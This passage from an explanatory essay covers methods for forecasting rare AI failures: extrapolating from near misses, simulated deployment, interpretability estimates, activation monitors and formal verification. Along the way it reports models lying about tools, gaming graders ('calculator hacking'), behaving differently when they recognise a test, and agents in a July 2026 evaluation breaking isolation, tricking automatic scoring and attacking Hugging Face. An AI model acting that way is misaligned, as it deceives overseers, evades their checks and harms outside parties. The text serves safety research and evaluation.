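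Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that run slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a day in use, and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to about 1.3 years. AI developers have a similar advantage, since they can run many copies at once and don't have to wait for users to send requests. However, widely used language models answer billions of queries a day, so even very rare failures may occur often. Most of those failures would be tolerable, so the argument matters most where a single failure would be catastrophic.

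### Extrapolating from near misses

A test that records only "failed" or "didn't fail" throws away information, because a language model draws its answers at random. A model may refuse a dangerous request today and still have a one in 10,000 chance of answering it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. For a query x, it is

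p(x) = the probability that a randomly drawn answer to x shows the unwanted behaviour.

They use it to forecast failures that have not yet appeared in any test:

1. Measure p(x) for each test query. If the behaviour is one specific sentence, a forward pass gives its probability directly. Otherwise, draw many answers and count.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
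3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in n should reach, and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the one that gives a straight line here. In practice this means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the riskiest query by the same factor. With invented figures and a factor of two-thirds:

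| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | How the forecaster knows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Extrapolated |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Extrapolated |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sample sizes and models in that experiment, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This is an important advantage for safety because underestimates give false reassurance.

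Jones and colleagues also tried multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, varying the background instructions they gave the model. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose the bad action were off by 0.05 on average. They acknowledge that answers to such questions may not match what a model would do as an agent.

A large number of small risks can also add up. If the model answers each of n queries once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

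1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)).

If 100,000 queries each have an independent one in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 86%, although no single query looks dangerous.

Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, so they didn't count the same instructions worded differently. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key term, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. A larger problem is that the prediction depends entirely on ten values from one sample. If a rare type of query behaves quite differently and none is in the sample, the line won't reflect it. The method can predict much further beyond the sample than the 3/n rule because it assumes a shape for the distribution, which the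 3/n rule does not. Both methods assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, which is false when an attacker keeps adjusting a request until it works.

### Simulated deployment

Developers can get closer to the real distribution by reusing real conversations. The method that Williams and colleagues tested at OpenAI works as follows:

1. Pick messages at random from recent conversations between users and the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
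2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each kind on the list, fix the instructions for a grading model and count how often the behaviour occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to the new model's real conversations and compare.

They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results. Here are some of them, per 100,000 replies:

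| Misbehaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Over three releases, the correlation between forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. Even a crude forecast gets a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that simply copies the previous model's rates.

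Overall, the simulation did no better than copying the old rates. Williams and colleagues had planned to compare the two methods with a score that penalises a forecast more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the actual counts. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse.

The simulation was more useful for predicting the direction of large changes. OpenAI's older tests use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They cover nine kinds of forbidden content, which gives 27 cases over the three releases. In 13 of these, the rate of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the older tests in seven. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the older tests in 16. A forecast of "no change" can't predict any of these directions,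 and a developer deciding whether to release a model particularly wants to know what will get worse. But nobody knows beforehand which rates will change a lot, so 12 out of 13 overstates how far a developer can trust a new forecast.

The worst prediction was off by a factor of 21. It was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies in real conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4. Because the users' messages were now the right ones, any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors remained, including this one. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software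 from the kind that serves users, which they have since corrected. The failure therefore came from the simulated environment and had nothing to do with irreducibility.

The third step, the search for new misbehaviour, also had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found afterwards that the search would have revealed it before that model's release. This is encouraging, but it's a single example of a fairly common behaviour. OpenAI's experiments couldn't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of including it.

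### When use differs from the tests

If 1% of an agent's real jobs are of a kind that the testers never included, and it always fails on those, its failure rate in use will be 1%, however many tests it passed.

Williams and colleagues tested how much the choice of conversations matters by repeating their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That increase is fairly small for data that was years out of date, which suggests that ordinary chat changes slowly enough for old samples to be useful. But rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI adjusts its instructions to a model after release. People may also give a more capable model jobs that nobody would have given the old one, and samples of past conversations don't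 include those jobs.

Agents are harder to simulate because a run may include hundreds of commands that depend on files and services that have since changed. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems would solve that problem, but the model might leak data or damage files. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 runs of coding agents by its own employees. This second model had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past tool responses, as well as read-only access to some services. In a comparison with GPT-5.5 as the new model, a judging model picked the simulated run as the real one in 11.6% of cases without these aids and in 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected of a perfect imitation.

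### Models that recognise a test

Even well-chosen test cases can mislead if the model recognises them as tests (evaluation awareness) and behaves differently as a result. Williams and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete records to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. They also searched the original model's chain of thought for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for any reasoning about how people were overseeing or grading it.

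| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Traditional alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classifies the record as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | almost 100% |
| The chain of thought mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| The chain of thought discusses oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62% to 76% |

The copy seems to have relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it at the time or act on it. But the other two measures show that GPT-5.2 often did think about it in the alignment tests, and the monitoring models rated these thoughts as having more influence on its decisions there than in simulated deployment. OpenAI writes that models have become better at telling when they are being tested, and system cards for newer models still report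 signs of this.

Simulated deployment greatly reduces this problem, though it may not remove it. The percentages for real and simulated conversations are close, but the 21-fold error for GPT-5.4 shows that two settings can look alike and still produce very different behaviour. A model could behave well only in tests if it detected just one reliable difference between simulated and real conversations. The second and third measures also depend on what the model writes in its chain of thought. If future models leave such thoughts out, the percentages will fall without any change in awareness.

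Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the underlying problem mathematically. A model's action depends on the history of the interaction and on any clue about whether a test is under way. Suppose two models act identically when the clue indicates a test, but differently otherwise. If every test contains such a clue, each possible result is as likely for one model as for the other, so no finite set of tests can distinguish them. To show that such models are possible, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply when a prompt openly signalled a test. It behaved differently when the prompt conveyed the same thing only implicitly. This took only ordinary training on examples, but the training was deliberate, so the experiment doesn't establish how often such behaviour arises by accident.

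### Many explanations fit the same record

The philosopher Marcus Arvan takes this kind of argument much further. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he argues that nobody can ever reliably show that a language model is aligned with human values:

1. Researchers have to infer what a model has learned from a finite number of observations.
2. Any set of observations that fits "tell humans the truth" also fits "tell humans the truth until I gain power over them on a certain date, then lie".
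3. There are infinitely many harmful alternatives of this kind, and no observation made before the change can rule them out.
4. So safety tests can give only an illusion that a model is aligned.

Arvan's example date, 1 January 2026, has passed, but anyone can substitute a later one. The argument adapts a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that every emerald examined so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are green until some future date and blue after that".

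The second step is correct, and it doesn't depend on irreducibility. A program that checks the date and then either tells the truth or lies is about as simple as a program can be. Anyone who could read its code would predict the change immediately, but someone who sees only its answers can't. (Arvan thinks that looking inside a language model has the same limitation, because researchers still have only finitely many observations of its network.)

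One problem with the argument is that it applies to everything. All the evidence about a bridge is also consistent with the bridge holding until next March and then collapsing, yet engineers reasonably trust bridges. The argument applies to people too. It is also a problem for Arvan's own proposal that society should control AI as it controls people, with laws, incentives and police, because the evidence that a system responds to incentives is just as finite as the evidence that it tells the truth.

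The number of harmful alternatives also doesn't show that they are likely. Suppose a forecaster starts out 99% confident that a model will always be truthful, and spreads the remaining 1% over an infinite list of dates on which the model might start to lie. The combined probability of all those harmful possibilities is still only 1%. Each date that passes without a change rules out one of them and makes the forecaster slightly more confident that the model will stay truthful.

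However, a clean record doesn't change the odds between "always truthful" and "truthful until some future date", since both predicted the same record. The forecaster's confidence that the model won't change later must come from something else, such as knowledge of how training works. That knowledge is reassuring about an arbitrary date, because ordinary training wouldn't reward a model for planning to lie from next March. It's less reassuring about a model that behaves well only when someone is checking. Training rewards behaviour that graders approve of, and a model might learn to seek their approval only when they are looking.

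So Arvan's argument is weak as a general proof, but it has force when a model can recognise a condition for misbehaving that testers can't reproduce. A tester can tell a model that the date is 2030 and see how it behaves. It's much harder to convince a capable model that it controls a country's power stations, and testers can't safely give it real control to see what it would do.

Santos-Grueiro reasons similarly but concludes only that tests can't single out one explanation of a model's behaviour. Tests can still find failures and provide evidence about how the model behaves in the conditions they cover. Williams and colleagues' forecasts support this, since they extrapolated from finite records to conversations that hadn't yet taken place, and most were roughly right. Their success doesn't refute Arvan's scenario, which involves a situation unlike any in the record.

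### When the test does the damage

All these methods assume it is safe to run the copy. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the incident happened "during evaluation of our models".

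OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for ways to trick the automatic scoring instead. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, although it had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI tools to analyse the enormous records.

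The test itself caused harm before anyone could use its results to prevent it. Running a copy first is safer than running the original only if the copy can't reach anything that matters. The 3/n rule is also valid only for independent runs, and the 1,200 agents weren't independent because they shared what they found.

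## Predicting from inside the network: interpretability

Tests show only what a model does on the inputs people try, so estimating how often a very rare failure occurs takes an enormous number of runs. But developers also have the weights. Interpretability is the study of what a network's weights and activations (the numbers it computes during a forward pass) do, and it might provide forecasts that no feasible number of tests could.

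Much of the research in this field explains an answer that a model has already given. That helps people find the cause of a failure, but it doesn't rebut the argument from irreducibility. To rebut it, researchers would need to use the weights or activations to establish a statement about behaviour on many inputs, with less computation than running the model on all of them. An example would be "This agent deletes a backup in fewer than one job in a billion." Such a statement may be possible even if every single run is irreducible, because it doesn't include the result of any particular run.

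### From one unit to many layers

In many networks, a unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). Suppose that z is normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The unit's average output over all inputs is then

∫₀^∞ z × e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

One could also draw 10,000 values of z and average the outputs. Single outputs have a standard deviation of about 0.584, so the standard error of the average is 0.584/√10,000, or about 0.006. Reducing the error to 0.0006 would take a million samples, while the formula gives the average to any desired precision.

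The advantage is greater for rare events. Under a normal distribution, z exceeds 6 in about one in a billion cases. A sample of 10,000 would almost certainly include no such cases, and by the 3/n rule would show only that the rate is below about 1 in 3,300.

Many layers make this much harder, because units in later layers combine outputs that depend on the same inputs. Suppose one unit outputs max(0, z), another outputs max(0, −z), and each is positive half the time. The two are never positive at once. If a later unit caused a deletion only when both were positive, it would never cause one, but treating the two outputs as independent would give an estimate of 25%.

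To avoid such mistakes, an estimator has to keep track of how units vary together. One way to describe this is by the average products of their outputs, but a layer of 256 units has 32,896 such averages for two outputs (including squares), 2.8 million for three and 183 million for four. An exact calculation might have to consider every pattern of zero and non-zero outputs, and a single layer can have up to 2²⁵⁶ such patterns. Practical methods therefore keep only some of this information. Each layer's approximation is the starting point for the next, so errors can build up with depth.

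### Estimates from weights

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic and then train the model to reduce that estimate. Its post *Competing with sampling* shows how this could take fewer samples, using the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold. If each holds for one input in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million samples, compared with about 10¹⁸ to measure the catastrophe directly. The calculation requires independence, an assumption that failed for separately written versions of a program.

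The centre's general conjecture is the matching sampling principle. If someone averages 1/ε² random runs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the outputs. The principle holds that an algorithm can be at least as accurate in about the same time by reasoning from the network's weights, provided that it also gets a short explanation of the network's structure. ("Short" means no more than roughly the size of the network, and people may find the explanation as unreadable as the weights.)

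The algorithm may run the network on some inputs, but it must not assume that unchecked inputs resemble the checked ones. Suppose it checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, the network outputs 1 on all 100, and nothing in the network's structure explains why. If the algorithm's estimate for the unchecked inputs averages zero, its overall estimate is 100/2ⁿ, whereas a sampler would estimate 1. This rule exists because training optimises a model to look good to people, so its behaviour on checked inputs may be a poor guide to the rest.

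The principle is compatible with irreducibility because it allows the algorithm about as much time as the runs it replaces take. In general, the algorithm is only expected to match sampling. The centre expects it to save much more time on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure to exploit.

So far the best results are for networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated the average output of simple layered networks whose inputs are normally distributed. Their method works as follows:

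1. Start with the means and covariances of the inputs, which are known exactly.
2. Calculate how the weights of the next layer change them.
3. Estimate how applying max(0, z) changes them. The results are no longer normally distributed, so also track some higher-order cumulants, which measure the departure from a normal distribution.
4. Repeat for each layer, and report the mean of the output.

This method never runs the network on an input. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently wide networks, it needs about n times less computation than sampling, where n is the number of units per layer. The proof covers units with polynomial activation functions and fairly small target errors. In experiments with max(0, z) units and layers 256 wide, their best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with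 four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

They also estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Sampling is nearly useless for estimating such small probabilities with that much computation, because 5,695 samples would usually contain no such event.

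These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the methods often have a longer running time than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised them for real hardware. Deep networks also remain a problem. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) offered outsiders at least $100,000 in total prizes for improving the algorithms, starting with networks of eight hidden layers.

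The centre also conjectured a stronger version of the principle, now known to be false, that a method of this kind could always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this is true for several problems, but that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The original principle, which only requires matching sampling, is still open.

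### Trained networks

Training can make particular combinations of many units important, and a method that tracks only the simplest relationships between units may miss them. The centre proposes watching training and recording each new piece of structure as it forms, so that the estimator can track it. Explaining the model this way might take as much computation as training it. The centre would accept the extra computation because it considers it a small burden compared with a catastrophe. It has made partial progress on networks with one hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained.

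The centre has also studied transformers. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares ways to estimate how often random inputs make a particular rare token the model's top choice. Some methods extrapolated from the model's activations and beat ordinary sampling, but the most accurate ones still relied on running the model. They used importance sampling, which runs the model more often on inputs that make the rare token more likely and then corrects for that choice.

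This is far from a complete explanation of a large model, as Hilton (2026) shows in *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest network that the centre's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They tried hard to understand one with 432 and failed. Their standard for understanding is unusually demanding, but commercial models have billions of weights.

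### Compact proofs

A proof guarantees its result, whereas an estimate can be wrong without anyone noticing. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) uses explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. The transformers had learned to pick the largest of a few numbers. For four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, and running the model on all of them proves its accuracy. A shorter proof has to use a fact about the weights that covers many inputs at once, such as that the model always attends more to larger numbers.

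The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. Proof length is therefore a useful measure of whether an explanation provides a shortcut.

The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which could change a score by up to 0.1 in either direction. If the effects are independent, their total will typically be about 1 or less. But a proof can't rely on independence, so it has to cover the case where they all point the same way and add up to 10. Over several layers, these worst-case allowances can make a guarantee worthless even if the model almost never makes a mistake.

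Later work extended the approach to networks that had learned to combine reorderings of five items. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) reports a proof method three times as fast as checking every input. The method guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. A threefold speedup is small, and these tasks have so few inputs that checking them all is easy. The method would be much more useful if the speedup grew with the number of inputs, but nobody has achieved that for a large language model.

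### How hard it is to find an explanation

Even if a short explanation exists, finding it may take too much computation. Interpretability researchers use "circuit" to mean a part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. Finding a circuit might mean looking for the smallest set of units that still gives the original output when all the others are switched off. A network with 1,000 units has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many such searches are intractable in the worst case, and that for many of them even a good approximation is intractable to find.

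Less ambitious searches can be easy. One example is looking for any set of units that works and contains at least one unit whose removal would make it fail. With the units in any order, keeping all 1,000 works and keeping none fails, so there is a number k for which the first k units work and the first k − 1 don't. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a k in about ten tests. The resulting set may be far from the smallest, but the search identifies a unit that matters, which could be enough for someone who wants to change the behaviour.

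Estimating averages has a similar worst case. A network can represent a logical formula with 100 yes-or-no inputs, and output 1 when the inputs satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise. Its average output is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution, and deciding whether it has one is NP-hard. Random formulas can be much easier. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that compete with sampling at estimating what fraction of inputs satisfies a random formula.

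A trained network is not random and is usually not a worst case. The greater worry is that a network's weights could hide what it does. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a model's weights this way, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless. This is another reason the centre wants to watch training. Ordinary training doesn't deliberately scramble anything, but a developer who receives a finished model from someone else can't watch how it was trained.

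### Are single neurons understandable?

Researchers moved away from studying single neurons because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Many researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts and studied that network instead.

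In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The new percentages are preliminary and depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

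In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron adds the name "John" to the output for prompts that look unrelated, some about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and others about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. However, making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons.

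The number of neurons involved makes a short explanation difficult. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a small share matter at a time. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested this in 23 models by switching off as many neurons as possible without raising the loss by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Because loss is an average, a small rise could also hide a large change in some rare behaviour.

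Cammarata may be right about neurons, but that wouldn't necessarily give anyone a shortcut to predicting what a network will do. In Rule 30, each cell follows a table with eight entries, which anyone can understand completely, yet nobody knows a quick way to compute the centre column. Understanding a network's parts makes it easier to look for a shortcut and to find which parts affect a behaviour such as deleting files, but whether a shortcut exists depends on how the parts interact.

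### Reading a model while it runs

An activation monitor reads a model's internal numbers during a forward pass and looks for signs of trouble. A simple one multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d.

With 5,000 activations, this takes 5,000 multiplications, a tiny fraction of the work in the pass. If the score is too high, the software can stop the agent before it runs the command.

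This is different from predicting in advance, because the model must already have processed the input and the monitor warns only about what the model is about to do. When an agent is choosing its twelfth command, the monitor can't reliably warn about the three-hundredth, which will depend on files and results that the agent hasn't seen. But irreducibility is no obstacle to a monitor, which doesn't have to run faster than the model and only has to finish before the command takes effect.

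Monitors can use single neurons to detect harmful text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons generally did this better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

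Other tools translate activations into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that reads out concepts a model is using at intermediate layers, before they appear in its text. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders produce whole passages of text, which can reveal that a model is aware it is being evaluated even when its chain of thought doesn't mention it. In one experiment, an AI auditor investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned found the root cause more effectively with these tools than with the alternatives.

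Interpretability methods are valuable where a model's own text is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Lindsey's update, published on 3 December 2026, also describes how Anthropic's team has moved away from aiming mainly at a full understanding of a network's mechanisms, which has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Tools that turn activity into text are becoming the basis of Anthropic's production monitors, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from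 ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Monitoring is difficult partly because harmful commands are rare. In a hypothetical case, ten commands in a million are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. It will stop nine harmful commands, miss one, and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm the missed command does.

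### An argument from irreducibility against interpretability

The 2022 essay *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that studying a model's internals is unlikely to produce the predictions that safety requires. Its reasoning is roughly:

1. Advanced AI systems resemble ecosystems and brains. They have many interacting parts, and they can create conditions that nobody listed beforehand.
2. Ecosystems often have irreducible dynamics, so an advanced AI acting in its environment plausibly does too.
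3. The cheapest way to predict such an agent is therefore to run it in the same environment, and data about its internals offer no shortcut.
4. Coarse-grained models can still make robust predictions about new conditions, but only limited ones. Safety plans should rely on simple measures, such as restricting the actions available to the AI.

The analogy in the first two steps is weak evidence. Ecologists often don't know all the species present, let alone how they interact, so a failed forecast may only reflect missing data. The same weakness affects the essay's main cautionary example, the Human Brain Project, an expensive attempt to simulate a brain whose failure the essay blames on irreducibility. The critics it quotes complained instead that the project was premature and had sidelined cognitive scientists. Nobody had a complete record of a brain's connections, whereas a developer has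 an exact copy of every weight. The essay anticipates this objection and argues that better access would speed up the work only moderately because the irreducibility would remain, but this assumes what the analogy was supposed to show.

Step 3 is reasonable for the exact behaviour of an irreducible agent, but it doesn't follow for averages and other broad features. Wu and colleagues estimated averages from weights alone, using less computation than sampling. Their random networks are far simpler than an agent, so their result refutes only the general claim that internal data can't provide a shortcut.

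The essay also treats coarse-grained models as an alternative to studying the internals, although a good coarse-grained model may come from the internals. For example, Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse version of rule 146 follows from the rule's table, so it holds for every starting row. Watching many runs might have suggested the same pattern, but wouldn't have shown that it always holds.

I think the essay is much stronger as a forecast about research than as an argument from irreducibility. It warned that a detailed understanding of very large models might be out of reach in a short time, and by late 2026 two leading teams had moved away from that as their main goal. They did so because the work was difficult and other problems were urgent, which could both be true even if the models were not irreducible. The essay is also right that an agent's environment matters, since studying the weights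 cannot reveal what files the agent will encounter or how other people will reply to it.

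## Proving properties for all inputs: formal verification

Neither clean tests nor an estimate from the weights can rule out that some input would make the file-tidying agent delete a backup. Formal verification means proving that a system meets a specification for every input the specification covers. Irreducibility doesn't rule out such proofs, for the same reason that it doesn't rule out estimates from the weights. The compact proofs of small transformers relied on an explanation of how each network works, but most verifiers need only the weights.

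### How a proof covers infinitely many inputs

Take a network with one input x, which can be any number from −1 to 1, and two units whose outputs it adds:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1. The simplest method, interval bounds, replaces every number with a range. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This proves that y is at most 2 for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them. The method doesn't prove that y is at most 1, because it adds the two units' maximum outputs even though they occur at different inputs (x = 1 for the first unit and x = −1 for the second).

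Splitting on the sign of x solves the problem. If x is at least 0, the second unit outputs 0 and y = x. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, and the two cases cover every input.

The sum of n such pairs, each with its own input, has a true maximum of n, but the interval bound is 2n. Fixing the sign of one input lowers the bound by 1, so this method reaches n only after fixing all the signs, which takes 2ⁿ cases. With 50 pairs, that is about 10¹⁵ cases.

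A better bound avoids all of them. Between −1 and 1, the graph of max(0, x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and the graph of max(0, −x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. So

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The x cancels because both lines are written in terms of the same input, a connection that intervals lose. For n pairs, the same calculation gives n with no splitting, so only the cruder method needed the 2ⁿ cases.

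Linear bounds can also be too loose. The function max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5, but the best bound that straight lines like these can prove is 0.75. Splitting at x = 0.5 gives the exact answer. Modern verifiers therefore combine the two ideas in a method called branch and bound:

1. Calculate bounds on the output over the whole set of inputs.
2. If the bounds prove the property, stop. If a search finds an input that violates it, report that input and stop.
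3. Otherwise, pick a unit whose input could be positive or negative, and treat the two cases separately.
4. Repeat for each case until every case has an answer or time runs out.

Once the sign at every unit is fixed, the network is a linear formula, whose maximum is easy to find. For networks of this kind, the method can therefore always determine whether the property holds, given enough time. A verifier that stops after step 2 is sound, but it sometimes returns "unknown".

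Loose bounds get looser as a network gets deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, replaced some of the linear bounds in a verifier with intervals to save memory. This shifted the final bounds by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 units, and by up to 792 in one with six layers. The six-layer bounds were still sound, but too loose to be useful. The number of weights matters less by itself. They also calculated bounds for a network with more than a billion weights but only one hidden layer, using about 27 gigabytes of memory.

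### Hardness results and their scope

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying properties of networks of max(0, z) units is NP-complete. Their proof translates each logical formula into a network that can produce a forbidden output exactly when the formula has a solution. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can determine whether a property holds for every such network and property.

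The same translation supplies test cases for the yearly contest VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 networks that encode random formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Four of the competing tools solved all 100, so even networks built from an NP-hard problem can be easy to verify at this size.

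Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved a stronger result for transformers in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*. They studied a simplified class in which each position attends to a single position, whereas a language model takes a weighted average over many. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve with an exponential amount of memory. No polynomial-time method can solve it, whether or not P equals NP.

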